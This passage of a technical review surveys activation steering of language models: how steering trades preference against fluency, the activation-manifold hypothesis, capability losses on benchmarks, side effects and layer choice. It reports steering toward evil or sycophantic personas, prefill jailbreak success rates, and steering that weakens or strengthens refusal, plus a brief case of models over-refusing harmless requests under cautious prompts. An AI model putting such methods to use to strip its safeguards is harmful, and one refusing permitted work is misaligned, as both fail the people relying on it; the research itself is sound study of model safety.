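The two leanings have probabilities that sum to 1, so adding the probabilities of the answers recovers the shared part, which they call U:

U = P(A₊ | q) + P(A₋ | q)

utility log-odds = log [U / (1 − U)]

As an invented example, suppose an unsteered model gives a positive restaurant review a probability of 3% and a negative one 1%. The preference log-odds are log 3, or 1.1, and the utility log-odds are log(0.04/0.96), or −3.2. Steering then changes the probabilities to 0.9% and 0.1%. The preference log-odds rise to log 9, or 2.2, so the model favours praise more strongly, although the positive review is less than a third as likely as before. The utility log-odds fall to −4.6, so the model is worse at writing a review.

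Xu and colleagues tracked both quantities at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B and layer 14 of Qwen 2.5 7B, both about halfway through the network. Their tasks covered statements associated with psychopathy, open-ended questions about power-seeking, and ten concepts from AxBench, a benchmark for steering. The preference curve typically had the linear rise and plateau described earlier, with a transitional region between them. Utility fell as the steering strength moved away from zero in either direction, then eventually stabilised too.

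The curves had much the same shape when the researchers scaled a fine-tuned weight change instead of a steering vector, so the trade-off is not specific to adding vectors. They used the trade-off to design SPLIT, a training method that rewards both preference and utility.

### The activation-manifold hypothesis

To explain the curves, Xu and colleagues propose that natural activations occupy a thin, possibly curved region, or manifold, within the much larger space of possible activations. Inputs that the model handles well produce activations in or near this region. The further a push moves an activation from the region, the less reliably the later layers can decode it. A small push might keep the activation close to the region even if a large push in the same direction moves it out.

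The hypothesis becomes a formula through a factor D(α), which represents how reliably the later layers decode an activation at strength α. It is 1 at best and falls toward 0:

D(α) = (1 + (α − α₀)² / L)^(−p)

Here α₀ is the strength at which the steered activation lies closest to the region, L sets how far the reliable range extends, and p sets how steeply reliability falls beyond it. Positive and negative pushes have their own values. The predicted curves are

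preference log-odds = (kα + c) × D(α) + b

utility log-odds = c′ × D(α) + b′

The constant k measures how well the steering vector lines up with the direction that controls preference, and b, b′, c and c′ are also constants. Utility has no kα term because Xu and colleagues assume the steering vector is roughly perpendicular to the direction that controls utility. While D is close to 1, preference changes linearly with α. At large strengths, D shrinks in proportion to α^(−2p), so preference levels off if p is ½ and falls back if p is larger.

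The formulas fit the measured curves closely. The table shows R² for difference-of-means vectors, averaged over the three tasks. An R² of 1 means a perfect fit, and a negative value means a worse fit than a flat line at the average of the measured values.

| Model and measure | Fitted on training examples | Fitted again on test examples | Training curve applied to test examples |
|---|---|---|---|
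| Gemma 2 9B, preference | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.53 |
| Gemma 2 9B, utility | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, preference | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.87 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, utility | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.78 |

The last column is the hardest test because the curve has to predict examples it was not fitted to. Gemma's average of 0.53 includes an R² of −0.14 on the psychopathy task. Trained steering vectors did better than difference-of-means vectors, with averages of 0.77 to 0.88 for preference and 0.98 or 0.99 for utility.

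A good fit is only weak evidence for the explanation behind the formula. The preference curve has nine adjustable constants and the utility curve has eight, enough to match many smooth curves. Xu and colleagues never measured how far the steered activations were from natural ones. They inferred the constants in D from the model's answers, which D is supposed to explain. They also used separate versions of D for preference and utility. If a single decoding failure lies behind both curves, one version should fit both, which would have been a harder test.

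In some of Xu and colleagues' settings, a small push raised utility slightly. They suggest that the unsteered activation may not lie exactly on the manifold, but there is a simpler explanation. Their prepared answers are not a sample of the model's training text, so the slope at zero can be negative, as with the unexpectedly cheerful text. A small push can then make the answers more likely without moving the activation closer to the manifold.

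The difference between positive and negative steering is equally ambiguous. *Steering at the Source* (2026) steered Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B toward and away from extreme personas. Coherence, scored by GPT-4.1-mini, collapsed earlier and more steeply when steering induced the persona than when it pushed the model toward neutral answers. An extreme persona may well lie further from ordinary activations, which could explain the difference, but the three-token example has the same asymmetry, with a loss of 0.27 at α = 1 and 0.18 at α = −1, because the most joyful word starts out rare.

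Strong steering may instead damage the text by expressing the concept so strongly that it crowds out other words. This is the only cause of damage in the simplified model, because its output layer decodes every activation equally well. The two explanations could be tested by making the steered activations more natural while keeping the concept equally strong. This should improve the text if the later layers are failing to decode unnatural activations, but not if the concept is simply too strong.

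### Does making the activations more natural help?

In two studies, steering along a curve through the model's activations disrupted its outputs less than steering in a straight line. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) examines how a model represents distributions of numbers. Its activations for distributions with means from 300 to 700 trace a curve. Moving an activation in a straight line between points on the curve produced predictions that matched none of the intended distributions well, while following the curve kept them much closer to the target. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) reports a similar result for questions such as "What is four days after Monday?" Following a curve fitted to the activations moved the model smoothly from one answer to the next, but a straight path gave outputs far from the model's normal ones.

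These experiments show that a straight path between two natural activations can fail in the middle even though both ends are natural, so the length of the push cannot be the whole problem. They are also consistent with what *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) suggests, that a straight steering direction may poorly approximate a curved representation. But numbers and weekdays have an obvious order that most steered traits lack, and neither result concerns the fluency of longer text.

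Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026) ran a broader test in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*. They trained a diffusion model, the type of network behind many image generators, on a billion activations from Llama models processing web text. They call the model a Generative Latent Prior (GLP). GLP learns to remove random noise added to the activations, which requires learning what natural activations look like.

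The researchers correct a steered activation by mixing it half and half with noise and having GLP remove the noise in 20 steps. The noise blurs the activation's details, and GLP replaces them with details typical of natural activations. This is meant to keep the broad content, including the steered concept, while removing whatever made the activation unnatural. More noise allows a stronger correction but destroys more of the original activation.

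The procedure does little harm to activations that need no correction. Applying it to unsteered activations in the 8-billion-parameter Llama model raised the model's loss on text by 0.05, whereas replacing the activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions raised it by 0.20.

Luo and colleagues then compared steering with and without the correction over a range of strengths, to find the best fluency available at each level of the concept. Comparing at the same level matters because a correction that merely weakened the steering would also improve fluency. GLP gave a better trade-off for 500 randomly chosen sparse-autoencoder features and for three personas (evil, sycophantic and hallucinating). It also improved steering toward positive and negative sentiment with difference-of-means vectors.

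In an example from Luo and colleagues, the uncorrected model was given the opening "as a young child" and repeated "I was a very good student" at a relative strength of 1.2. With the correction, at a higher strength of 1.6, it wrote about being "always fascinated by the story of the little girl" with a disability. They chose the two settings to have equal fluency scores, which are based on how probable the text is under a language model. Such scores penalize repetition too little, so the correction may have helped more than the equal scores suggest.

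Two further findings fit the hypothesis. GLP helped most when the push was at least as long as the activation, which is when a steered activation should be furthest from natural ones. In tests with a smaller Llama model, versions of GLP with more training improved steering more. The less-trained versions add the same noise, so they are a partial control. If the noise alone were breaking up repetitive loops, the quality of the denoising should have mattered much less.

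GLP repairs only part of the damage. For the evil persona, Luo and colleagues compared uncorrected steering with stronger, corrected steering, and both scored only 34 out of 100 for fluency. The corrected answers were more vividly evil but still contained phrases such as "carried out in the manner one of fear". GLP may be too imperfect to remove the rest. It also corrects each token's activation separately, so it cannot repair unnatural relationships between tokens, such as the same shift appearing at every position. But some of the remaining damage may come from the strength of the concept itself, and no correction could remove that damage without weakening the steering.

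Other attempts to keep activations natural suggest the same thing, though their comparisons are less careful. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) restores each steered activation to its original length and limits how far it can move along the steering vector. These safeguards consistently improved fluency, but the limit also caps the steering strength, so some of the improvement may come from weaker steering.

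*Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (2026) tests a model whose layers keep only the strongest parts of each activation, so they can discard unnatural parts that steering adds. As steering strength increased, this model lost fluency more slowly than an ordinary transformer, and its highest concept score was 0.23, against 0.18. The difference in architecture may have affected these results in other ways, and the paper says only that unnatural activations are "possibly" the cause of lost fluency.

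A more direct test would measure how unnatural each steered activation is and check whether that predicts the damage to the text when the concept is equally strong. Luo and colleagues suggest that GLP could measure unnaturalness, since it should denoise unusual activations less well, but they have not yet used it that way.

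## How much fluency and capability does steering cost?

Published estimates of the loss from steering range from almost nothing to most of a model's capability. Mild steering often lowers benchmark scores by less than five percentage points. Steering strong enough to give a model an obviously different style has cut accuracy by more than ten points and made much of the text incoherent. The studies differ in steering strength, steering method and how they measure the loss, and some popular tests barely detect damage that a reader would notice at once.

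### Small losses and an early warning

Panickssery and colleagues concluded that CAA has little effect on general capability. They based this on testing Llama 2 13B Chat on 570 two-option MMLU questions, using seven steering vectors at multipliers of +1 and −1.

With positive multipliers, the seven scores average 0.63, the same as without steering, but with negative multipliers they average 0.60, and six of the seven are below the unsteered score. The drop in the average is nearly a quarter of the model's margin over chance. With 570 questions, each score has a standard error of up to 0.02, which could explain any one of the smaller differences but probably not the whole pattern.

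The test also used only small multipliers, because Panickssery and colleagues had found that larger ones made open-ended text worse, according to both GPT-4's ratings and human reading. The small loss therefore applies only to steering strengths chosen to limit damage to the text.

*Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) later found similarly small effects. The largest changes in accuracy on MMLU and TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, were typically below 5%. However, one of the unsteered models scored only 22% on MMLU, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so it had no above-chance accuracy for steering to reduce.

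In *Steering Without Side Effects*, Stickland, Lyzhov and colleagues (2024) gave an early warning about steering's effect on capability. They steered Llama 2 7B Chat to resist harmful requests by adding vectors at every token in layers 2 to 22. They measured capability with MT-Bench, a set of 80 multi-turn questions on subjects such as maths, coding and role-play, with answers graded by GPT-4. They also ran a prefill attack, in which the attacker writes the opening of a harmful answer and the model continues it.

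| Size of multiplier | MT-Bench score | Prefill attacks that succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.53 | 92% |
| 0.25 | 6.24 | 88% |
| 0.5 | 6.05 | 86% |
| 0.75 | 4.67 | 74% |

Raising the multiplier from 0 to 0.5 lowered the score by about half a point. Raising it to 0.75 lowered the score by another 1.4 points, and three-quarters of the attacks still succeeded. A footnote in the paper equates a loss of one point with roughly halving the compute used to pre-train the model. The comparison is loose and concerns a 2023 model, but it showed that a useful amount of steering could reduce capability considerably.

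Part of this loss may come from the new behaviour itself. A model that refuses harmless requests will do badly on MT-Bench, however well it writes. Stickland and colleagues tried two system prompts that urged caution, and the scores fell to 3.54 and 4.44 because the model refused too much.

To reduce this loss, they trained the model before steering it. On harmless prompts, the training pulled the steered model's token probabilities toward those of the original, unsteered model. At a multiplier of 0.75, the trained model scored 5.17 instead of 4.67, recovering about a quarter of the loss, while the attack success rate stayed at 74%. At 0.5, it scored 6.43, almost as high as the original model.

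### A large loss at a default setting

*Mind the Performance Gap* (Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues, 2026) tested Auto Steer, a tool from the interpretability company Goodfire. The user describes a behaviour in words, such as "be funny". The tool generates examples with and without the behaviour, finds the sparse-autoencoder features that distinguish them, and chooses new values for those features.

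The researchers tried 14 such descriptions on 171 MMLU questions, three from each subject. They asked Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B to reason in writing before choosing an answer. GPT-4o-mini then rated each response from 1 to 5 for the target behaviour and for coherence. In the prompting condition, they added the description to the question.

| Model | Condition | Behaviour | Coherence | MMLU accuracy |
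|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | Unsteered | 2.78 | 4.57 | 64.1% |
| 8B | Prompting | 2.98 | 4.62 | 66.2% |
| 8B | Auto Steer | 3.34 | 2.24 | 46.3% |
| 70B | Unsteered | 3.09 | 4.94 | 85.5% |
| 70B | Prompting | 3.11 | 4.94 | 86.9% |
| 70B | Auto Steer | 3.57 | 3.89 | 73.4% |

In the paper's headline comparison, accuracy was 66% with prompting and 46% with Auto Steer for one model, and 87% and 73% for the other. Compared with the unsteered models, Auto Steer lowered accuracy by 18 and 12 points.

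The effect on accuracy varied widely between behaviours, which the averages don't show. In the 8B model, steering toward concise or diplomatic answers left accuracy at 60.8%. Humour reduced it to 32.2%, emotion to 33.3%, and an "educational" style to 24.7%, no better than guessing. Accuracy generally fell more when the behaviour was further from the usual style of exam answers, which are already fairly diplomatic but rarely funny.

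Sprejer and colleagues counted a response as wrong if it lacked a valid answer tag, and missing tags were strongly associated with incoherent text. Their accuracy score therefore combines wrong choices with failures to give a usable answer. Both matter to a user, but the second doesn't show that steering made the model's knowledge inaccessible.

The comparison with prompting also needs care, because on the 70B model prompting raised the average behaviour score by only 0.02, while Auto Steer raised it by 0.48. A prompt that changed the answers as much might have reduced fluency or capability more. The study also used only the recommended steering strength, and a weaker setting might have kept much of the behaviour with less loss.

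### Adding a concept and removing toxicity

The kind of model and the task can matter as much as the method. Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) compared three steering methods with prompting and fine-tuning in *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*. They used three Qwen3 models, with 0.6, 8 and 14 billion parameters, and SmolLM3 3B. They tested a base version of each model, trained only to continue text, and an instruction-tuned version, trained further to follow requests.

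The researchers applied one of the steering methods, CAA, to the attention outputs of every layer. Inference-Time Intervention (ITI) also shifts attention outputs, but takes its direction from a classifier trained to separate wanted from unwanted examples. Linear AcT fits a linear map that moves the distribution of unwanted activations toward that of wanted activations. For prompting, the researchers used lines such as "You are an expert of X", and for fine-tuning they trained a small set of extra weights on 400 sentences about the concept.

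The first task was to add one of 60 concepts, such as carrots or golf, to responses to general requests like "Tell a story." Each combination of model, method and concept produced 1,000 texts of up to 100 tokens. A larger model, OLMo 2 32B, scored each text from 0 to 2 for presence of the concept, fluency and relevance to the request.

When steering succeeded in adding the concept to the base models' output, the text became markedly less fluent and relevant. Often the model just repeated the concept, as when SmolLM3 wrote "If you are a carrot, then you are a carrot" over and over. CAA had the best balance of the three steering methods, but prompting and fine-tuning produced more of the concept in more fluent text. Steering was also less effective in larger models.

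In the instruction-tuned models, steering barely raised concept scores above those of unsteered models, so fluency stayed close to the maximum of 2.

Macocco and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning makes models resistant to steering, but these models may just need stronger steering. The researchers ran a small search over fine-tuning settings but describe no such search over steering strength. Others have steered instruction-tuned models. Louapre, for example, got Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to produce text claiming to be a large metal structure. A fairer test would raise the relative steering strength until the base and instruction-tuned models expressed the concept equally, then compare their fluency.

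The ranking reversed when the task was to remove toxicity. On prompts designed to provoke toxic text, all three steering methods reduced toxicity more than prompting or fine-tuning did, often by a wide margin. The effect was again weaker, though still present, in instruction-tuned models. A plausible reason for the reversal is that adding a concept requires specific new content, whereas almost any harmless continuation counts as a successful removal. The fluency ratings come from the concept-adding task, so it is unclear how much fluency the models lost when steered away from toxicity.

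### Which measures of fluency work?

Macocco and colleagues also checked whether measures that take little compute agree with the judge's fluency ratings, comparing averages for 48 combinations of model and method. Perplexity, calculated by a separate unsteered model, had a rank correlation of zero with fluency. The type-token ratio, the number of distinct words divided by the total number of words, had a correlation of 0.81.

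Four of the texts they generated show why. The perplexities are theirs, and the ratios follow from counting the words.

| Text | Perplexity | Type-token ratio |
|---|---|---|
| "Carrots are carrot, carrots are carrot", repeated | 4.3 | 0.17 |
| Two plain sentences about the carrot as a plant | 5.2 | 0.58 |
| The opening of a story about a young rabbit | 17.5 | 0.90 |
| "What is the sound of the carrot?" | 50.3 | 0.86 |

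The worst text gets the best perplexity scores. Perplexity also penalises unusual but well-formed writing. Fine-tuned models in particular wrote original, rather florid sentences that were fluent but hard to predict.

The judge's ratings are imperfect, but they agreed reasonably well with human ratings. The researchers rated about 1,200 texts without knowing which model or method had produced them. Their agreement with the judge was 0.78 for the concept, 0.62 for fluency and 0.46 for relevance, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

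Within a single model and method, perplexity may still rise with damage until repetition begins, despite the correlation of zero across the 48 averages. Those averages mix repetitive steered text, which lowers perplexity, with inventive fine-tuned text, which raises it. The type-token ratio also has limits. A random list of different words gets a perfect score, and long texts score lower than short ones because common words recur. The ratio is useful for detecting repetition, the failure that steering most often causes, but only when comparing texts of similar length.

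Measuring the steered model's perplexity on ordinary human text avoids the problem of loops, because the model doesn't generate the text. But even then, a model can make errors while its perplexity is low. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) proves that if a transformer of a common type predicts any sequence accurately and confidently, there is another sequence that it gets wrong despite very low perplexity. The theorem doesn't show that such sequences are common in normal text.

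### What multiple-choice tests miss

Steering can make a model's writing incoherent while barely changing its MMLU score. In *Steering at the Source*, steering toward and away from six personas changed MMLU accuracy by no more than 0.5% for every persona except hallucination, even at strengths where coherence had collapsed. Scores on IFEval, which tests whether responses follow checkable instructions such as word limits, fell modestly but did not reflect the early stages of the collapse.

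A likely reason is that a multiple-choice test exposes the model to very little steering. In *Steering Under Compression*, Bhandari and Wade (2026) scored MMLU from a single forward pass and added the vector only once per question, at the last token. Accuracy stayed flat across all the strengths they tried. Adding the vector at all token positions instead reduced accuracy from 0.80 to 0.36.

Steering is much more likely to damage free text. If the user steers each new token, a 300-token answer is steered 300 times. Each damaged token also becomes part of the input for the next one, so errors can build up.

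The number of tokens steered helps to reconcile other results. *Steering at the Source* steers only the response, which may be just a few tokens on MMLU, and leaves the question unsteered. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* adds its vectors throughout the prompt, and MMLU accuracy fell as steering toward evil grew stronger. CAA normally doesn't steer the user's prompt, so the reassuring MMLU scores of Panickssery and colleagues may also reflect steering on very few tokens.

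### Why the reported losses differ

The CAA and Auto Steer studies differ in several ways that could affect how much capability is lost. Panickssery and colleagues used multipliers of 1, averaged hundreds of example pairs into each vector, and scored a single answer letter. Sprejer and colleagues used a default setting strong enough to disrupt the text, let a tool pick the features, and scored the answer the model gave after writing out its reasoning. Neither study can show how much each difference contributed, but other studies have varied strength, method or measure within a single experiment.

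Strength has a large effect, especially near the point where the output breaks down. Bhandari and Wade found that steering barely changed MMLU scores, so they switched to GSM8K, a set of school maths problems that the model solves in writing. They steered three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters toward a different sentiment, usually at the strength that gave half the largest shift they could obtain. Accuracy in the uncompressed models fell by only 2 to 5 percentage points. The procedure favours small losses, however, because they tried 40% and then 30% of the maximum shift if the loss at half was 10 points or more.

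In their experiments on the length of the model's reasoning, they counted an output as a failure if it ran to the token limit or got stuck repeating itself. GSM8K scores fell by an average of 8 points at strengths where fewer than 5% of outputs failed, and by an average of 53 points where at least 30% failed.

*Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) also found a threshold when steering models to judge an argument's logic regardless of its content. Perplexity changed little at strengths of 0.4 to 0.6, where the steering worked best, but worsened significantly at 0.8 and above. Steering suppressed the content of the text, so scores on factual knowledge fell sharply, while scores on formal logic were often less affected.

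The loss of capability depends on the steering method, even with the same model and benchmark. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compares three methods on Llama 3.3 70B, all applied at every token. At the strengths chosen for use, steering toward honesty lowered MMLU scores by about 3 points with StMP, 13 with SwFC and 16 with StTP. The paper attributes the 16-point loss to over-steering, because StTP's honesty test misclassified neutral tokens and the method steered them too. With compassion as the target, StTP lowered the score by only 4 points.

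A broader comparison, *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), tested 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, on two Gemma 2 models. The damage, averaged over eleven measures of side effects, generally grew with the strength of the target concept. The table gives results for four steering methods on the 2-billion-parameter model, each at the strength with its best combined score for concept, relevance and fluency. A judge scored each of the three from 0 to 2. ReFT-r1 and PSR both learn their directions from training examples, and PSR also adjusts the strength at each token.

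| Method | Gain in concept | Loss of fluency | Loss of relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.27 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.68 | 0.21 | 0.32 |
| PSR, one layer | 0.78 | 0.38 | 0.59 |
| PSR, all layers | 1.31 | 0.07 | 0.48 |

PSR at all layers produced four times as much of the concept as the difference of means, with about a quarter of the loss of fluency. Much of the damage from the simplest vectors is therefore avoidable. But fluency alone understates the damage from PSR at all layers. The text loses little fluency but much of its relevance, because the model drifts away from the question to write about the concept.

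## Does steering one behaviour change others?

Steering toward one behaviour usually changes others too, even at strengths that leave the text fluent. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, steered three models toward about 50 behaviours each and scored the answers for 67 behaviours. Between a third and a half of the pairs they tested, each made up of a steered behaviour and a scored one, showed a measurable side effect.

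Some side effects are improvements. Yang and colleagues found that weak steering sometimes raised scores on unrelated tests, and that reversing the vector removed the gain or turned it into a loss. This suggests that the vectors were acting on specific other behaviours, because general disruption of the model would not depend on the vector's direction in this way.

### Early evidence from Claude 3 Sonnet

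In *Evaluating feature steering* (2024), Anthropic steered Claude 3 Sonnet with 29 sparse-autoencoder features related to social bias and political ideology, at strengths from −20 to 20 on the company's own scale. For all 29 features, accuracy on MMLU held up fairly well between −5 and 5 and fell sharply outside that range.

Within this moderate range, many features had the expected effect. Strengthening an anti-abortion feature, for example, increased anti-abortion answers by 50%. But it increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while a feature for immigration changed them by only 3.9%. A feature that responds to discussions of gender bias raised the model's gender-bias score by 10% and its age-bias score by 13%.

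Anthropic chose the features from the text that activates them, which is a poor guide to their effects on the model. A feature can respond to discussions of gender bias without controlling how biased the model is. One unexpected effect was beneficial, as a feature for considering multiple perspectives tended to lower bias scores in all nine categories tested. The scores were noisy because Anthropic sampled only ten answers per question, and the 29 features tested are a tiny fraction of the millions in the autoencoder. In a preliminary comparison, prompting had similar side effects, so the problem may not be specific to steering.

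### Why side effects are expected

One cause is overlap between directions. Suppose a model's score for behaviour B is the dot product r · h, where h is the activation and r is the direction that reveals B. Adding αv, where v is a steering vector for behaviour A, changes that score by

α(r · v) = α × (length of r) × (length of v) × cos θ

Here θ is the angle between r and v. The score for B stays the same only if the two directions are perpendicular. If their cosine is 0.3, a push of length 10 toward A also moves the activation 3 units toward B.

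Vectors for different behaviours can overlap because of the examples used to compute them. Examples of sycophancy and of kindness both contain a lot of agreement, so their difference-of-means vectors may share a component. *SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025) suggests a deeper cause called superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than its activations have dimensions, so the concepts have to share directions. The paper does not test this hypothesis.

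Steering one behaviour can also change another because later layers respond to the added vector as well as passing it on. If a matrix W approximates how a small change at the steered layer affects a later layer, the added vector αv becomes αWv there. The score for B then changes by α(r · Wv), which can be large even if r and v are perpendicular. The generated text also links behaviours, since longer answers have more room for examples and caveats.

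### How well does overlap predict side effects?

Raj used CAA vectors for seven behaviours, including sycophancy, refusal and corrigibility, to test the role of overlap. He steered toward each behaviour and measured the other six, giving 42 ordered pairs. He repeated this at seven depths in four models, for 1,176 measurements. He kept the relative strength η at 0.20 throughout, so differences in dose could not explain differences in the side effects.

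Overlap, measured by the cosine between two vectors, weakly predicted the sign of the side effect. The rank correlation between the cosine and the signed change averaged 0.29 and was positive in every model. This is unlikely to be chance, since none of the other 5,039 ways of relabelling the seven behaviours gave a correlation as strong. But overlap hardly predicted the side effect's size, since the correlation fell to 0.04 when Raj ignored the signs.

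Side effects were largest at a fractional depth of 0.42, where steering one behaviour changed another's score (on a scale from 0 to 1) by about 0.036 on average. At the other six depths, the average change was between 0.006 and 0.016. In three of the four models, most behaviours were also easiest to steer at or near a depth of 0.42. Side effects may therefore peak there because steering has larger effects of every kind at that depth, not because it is especially imprecise. Dividing the side effect by the intended effect at each depth would help distinguish between these explanations.

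If overlap between steering vectors caused most side effects, removing the overlap should remove those effects. *Do Personality Traits Interfere?* (Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim, 2026) tested this with the "Big Five" personality traits, which include openness and neuroticism. The researchers made the five vectors perpendicular to one another, then compared steering toward each trait with steering away from it. GPT-4o-mini rated the answers from 1 to 5.

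With the original vectors, steering Llama 3 8B toward openness instead of away from it raised openness by 3.1 points and lowered neuroticism by 3.5. With perpendicular vectors, the changes were 2.9 and 3.0, so the side effect was still as large as the intended effect. Fluency was also lower than in the team's earlier work with unadjusted vectors. *Persona Trait Independence in Activation Steering Depends on Framework Design* likewise reports that removing the overlap between trait vectors barely changed behaviour.

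These results don't rule out every kind of overlap. Even when two steering vectors are perpendicular to each other, either one may still overlap with the direction that reveals the other trait. The traits may also be hard to separate in writing, because a curious, open-minded answer tends to sound less anxious.

### Do later layers explain the rest?

Ong and colleagues provide the best evidence on later layers. They steered Gemma 3 4B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B near the middle of the network, using only strengths that did not make the text degenerate. The prompts ranged from coding problems to requests for emotional support. A judge model rated most behaviours from 1 to 4, and they fitted a line to show how each rating changed with steering strength.

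The median significant side effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points over the full range of strengths. The largest one in Gemma 3 4B was 1.09 points, when steering toward clear explanations of policy made the model show more initiative. In a small control test, steering in random directions changed ratings by about 0.007 points.

Many side effects were asymmetric. In Gemma 3 4B, steering toward thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs of behaviours with significant effects in both directions, 18% to 26% had opposite signs. The cosine between two steering vectors is the same in either order, so it cannot predict both effects correctly. Cosine measures explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects.

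To make better predictions, Ong and colleagues trained a linear probe for each behaviour to estimate the judge's rating from the activations four to five layers after the steered layer. They then fitted a matrix W that predicts those later activations from the activations at the steered layer. Both steps used only unsteered text. The predicted side effect is r · Wv, where r is the probe for the measured behaviour. The table gives the average rank correlation between predicted and measured side effects for behaviours whose steering results were held out.

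| Prediction | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine between steering vectors | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| Steering vector and probe, without W | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| Steering vector and probe, with W | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Limit set by measurement noise | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.91 |

Including W improved the predictions in all three models, as expected if later layers help to cause side effects. The improvement was modest, though, and in the Gemma models switching from steering vectors to probes helped more. Even the best predictions fell far short of the limit. They were more useful for the sign of the strongest predicted effects, which they got right 68% to 78% of the time, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common sign.

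The size of a side effect depended mainly on which behaviour was measured. This explained 34% to 49% of the variation, while the choice of steered behaviour explained 5% to 15%. Some behaviours are easier to change than others, which may be why Raj found that overlap was a poor predictor of size.

The side effects are also numerous partly because many of them reflect the same change. A single scale, from terse to elaborate answers, accounted for about 64% of the variation. For example, steering toward initiative also makes answers more explanatory and less concise. Length alone explained at most 19% of the measured effects, so the scale reflects more than word count.

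Individual results warrant some caution because they depend on the judge. A second judge model agreed closely with the first, but a human rater's ordering of the answers met the study's standard of agreement for only 4 of 15 behaviours.

Steering for the same behaviour can have opposite side effects in different models. When Siu and colleagues steered models to contradict their source material less often, Gemma 2 2B agreed more with left-leaning opinions and Llama 3.1 8B with right-leaning ones. Across their experiments on hallucination, political shifts ranged from 25% rightward to 28% leftward. Average changes in reasoning scores stayed below 2%, so a capability benchmark would have shown little sign of these shifts.

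### Persona vectors and preventative steering

A persona vector is a steering vector for a character trait, such as sycophancy or a tendency to hallucinate (make things up). Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced the term in 2025. Some traits respond to steering much more than others. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) tested 53 traits and found that steering mostly amplified exaggerated and undesirable styles. In one model, steering raised scores for hyperbole and impoliteness by more than 40 points on average but slightly lowered the score for respectfulness, which the model showed by default.

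Developers can reduce an unwanted trait by subtracting its persona vector while a model writes, as in ordinary steering, or by *adding* the vector during fine-tuning, which is called preventative steering. If the training data contain many hallucinated answers, fine-tuning would normally change the weights to make the model hallucinate more. The added vector already supplies much of that shift, so the weights need to change less. The developer removes the vector after training, and the model hallucinates less than it would have after ordinary fine-tuning.

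In *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, Chen and Arditi (2025) compared the two approaches while teaching 1,000 new facts to Qwen 2.5 7B. Ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy from about 6% to 93%, but also made the model hallucinate more. Subtracting the vector afterwards brought hallucination back to its original level, but cut accuracy on the new facts to 37% and substantially lowered MMLU scores. Preventative steering reduced hallucination by the same amount, with 79% accuracy on the facts and no loss on MMLU.

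The side effect on facts probably occurs because stating a newly learned fact and making one up both require the model to go beyond its original training data. A vector that suppresses one may therefore suppress the other. Chen and Arditi also tried preventative steering with harmless medical data and found a negligible effect on MMLU. But they did not test refusal, so these results could not show whether the method was safe.

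### What happens to refusal?

Steering for harmless traits can weaken a model's safety behaviour. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) therefore checked whether preventative steering changes refusal even when capability and fluency look normal. They fine-tuned three models on data showing either sycophancy or hallucination, while adding the matching persona vector at one layer with coefficients from 0 to 3.

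The table shows results on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. Attack success is the share of requests that the model fulfils, so a lower figure means more refusal. Each arrow runs from the result at a coefficient of 0 (ordinary fine-tuning) to the result at 3. The MMLU column covers all coefficients and both traits.

| Model | Attack success, hallucination | Attack success, sycophancy | MMLU accuracy |
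|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61% → 22% | 8% → 12% | 58.0–62.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 72% → 4% | 20% → 14% | 69.6–70.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 91% → 6% | 48% → 48% | 74.7–76.2% |

For a given model and trait, MMLU accuracy varied by at most 2.1 points across the coefficients, and coherence stayed flat or rose slightly. Neither measure would have revealed the large changes in refusal.

With hallucination, most of the improvement in refusal came at coefficients up to 1.25, where the models still scored above 96% for hallucination. Tang and colleagues conclude that the vector affects refusal more than hallucination. But the hallucination data seem to have weakened refusal, since without steering, attacks succeeded far more often than with the sycophancy data. The vector may mainly have prevented that damage. The hallucination scores were also close to their maximum, where they may miss real reductions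 in hallucination.

With sycophancy, the changes were smaller and the safety tests gave conflicting results. In Qwen 2.5 14B, attack success on HarmBench did not change, and the score on StrongREJECT, another test of harmful compliance, fell from 67% to 61%, an improvement. But on XSTest, compliance with unsafe prompts rose from 42% to 59%. Each result comes from a single training run, so small changes such as Llama's rise from 8% to 12% could be noise. Tang and colleagues ran the safety tests only on preventative steering, so it is unclear whether subtracting the same vectors after training would affect refusal more or less.

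## Which layers work best?

For broad behaviours such as refusal and sycophancy, steering usually works best a little before the middle of the network, at a fractional depth of about 0.35 to 0.5. That range is a reasonable place to start a search, but in some models steering works best at later layers, and some targets need layers near the beginning or the end. Many comparisons also use stronger steering at some layers than at others, which can make a layer look better or worse than it is.

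### How researchers compare layers

To find the best layer, researchers run a layer sweep. They compute a steering vector at each layer, add it at that layer only, and measure how much the behaviour changes. They usually use the same coefficient at every layer and choose the layer with the largest change.

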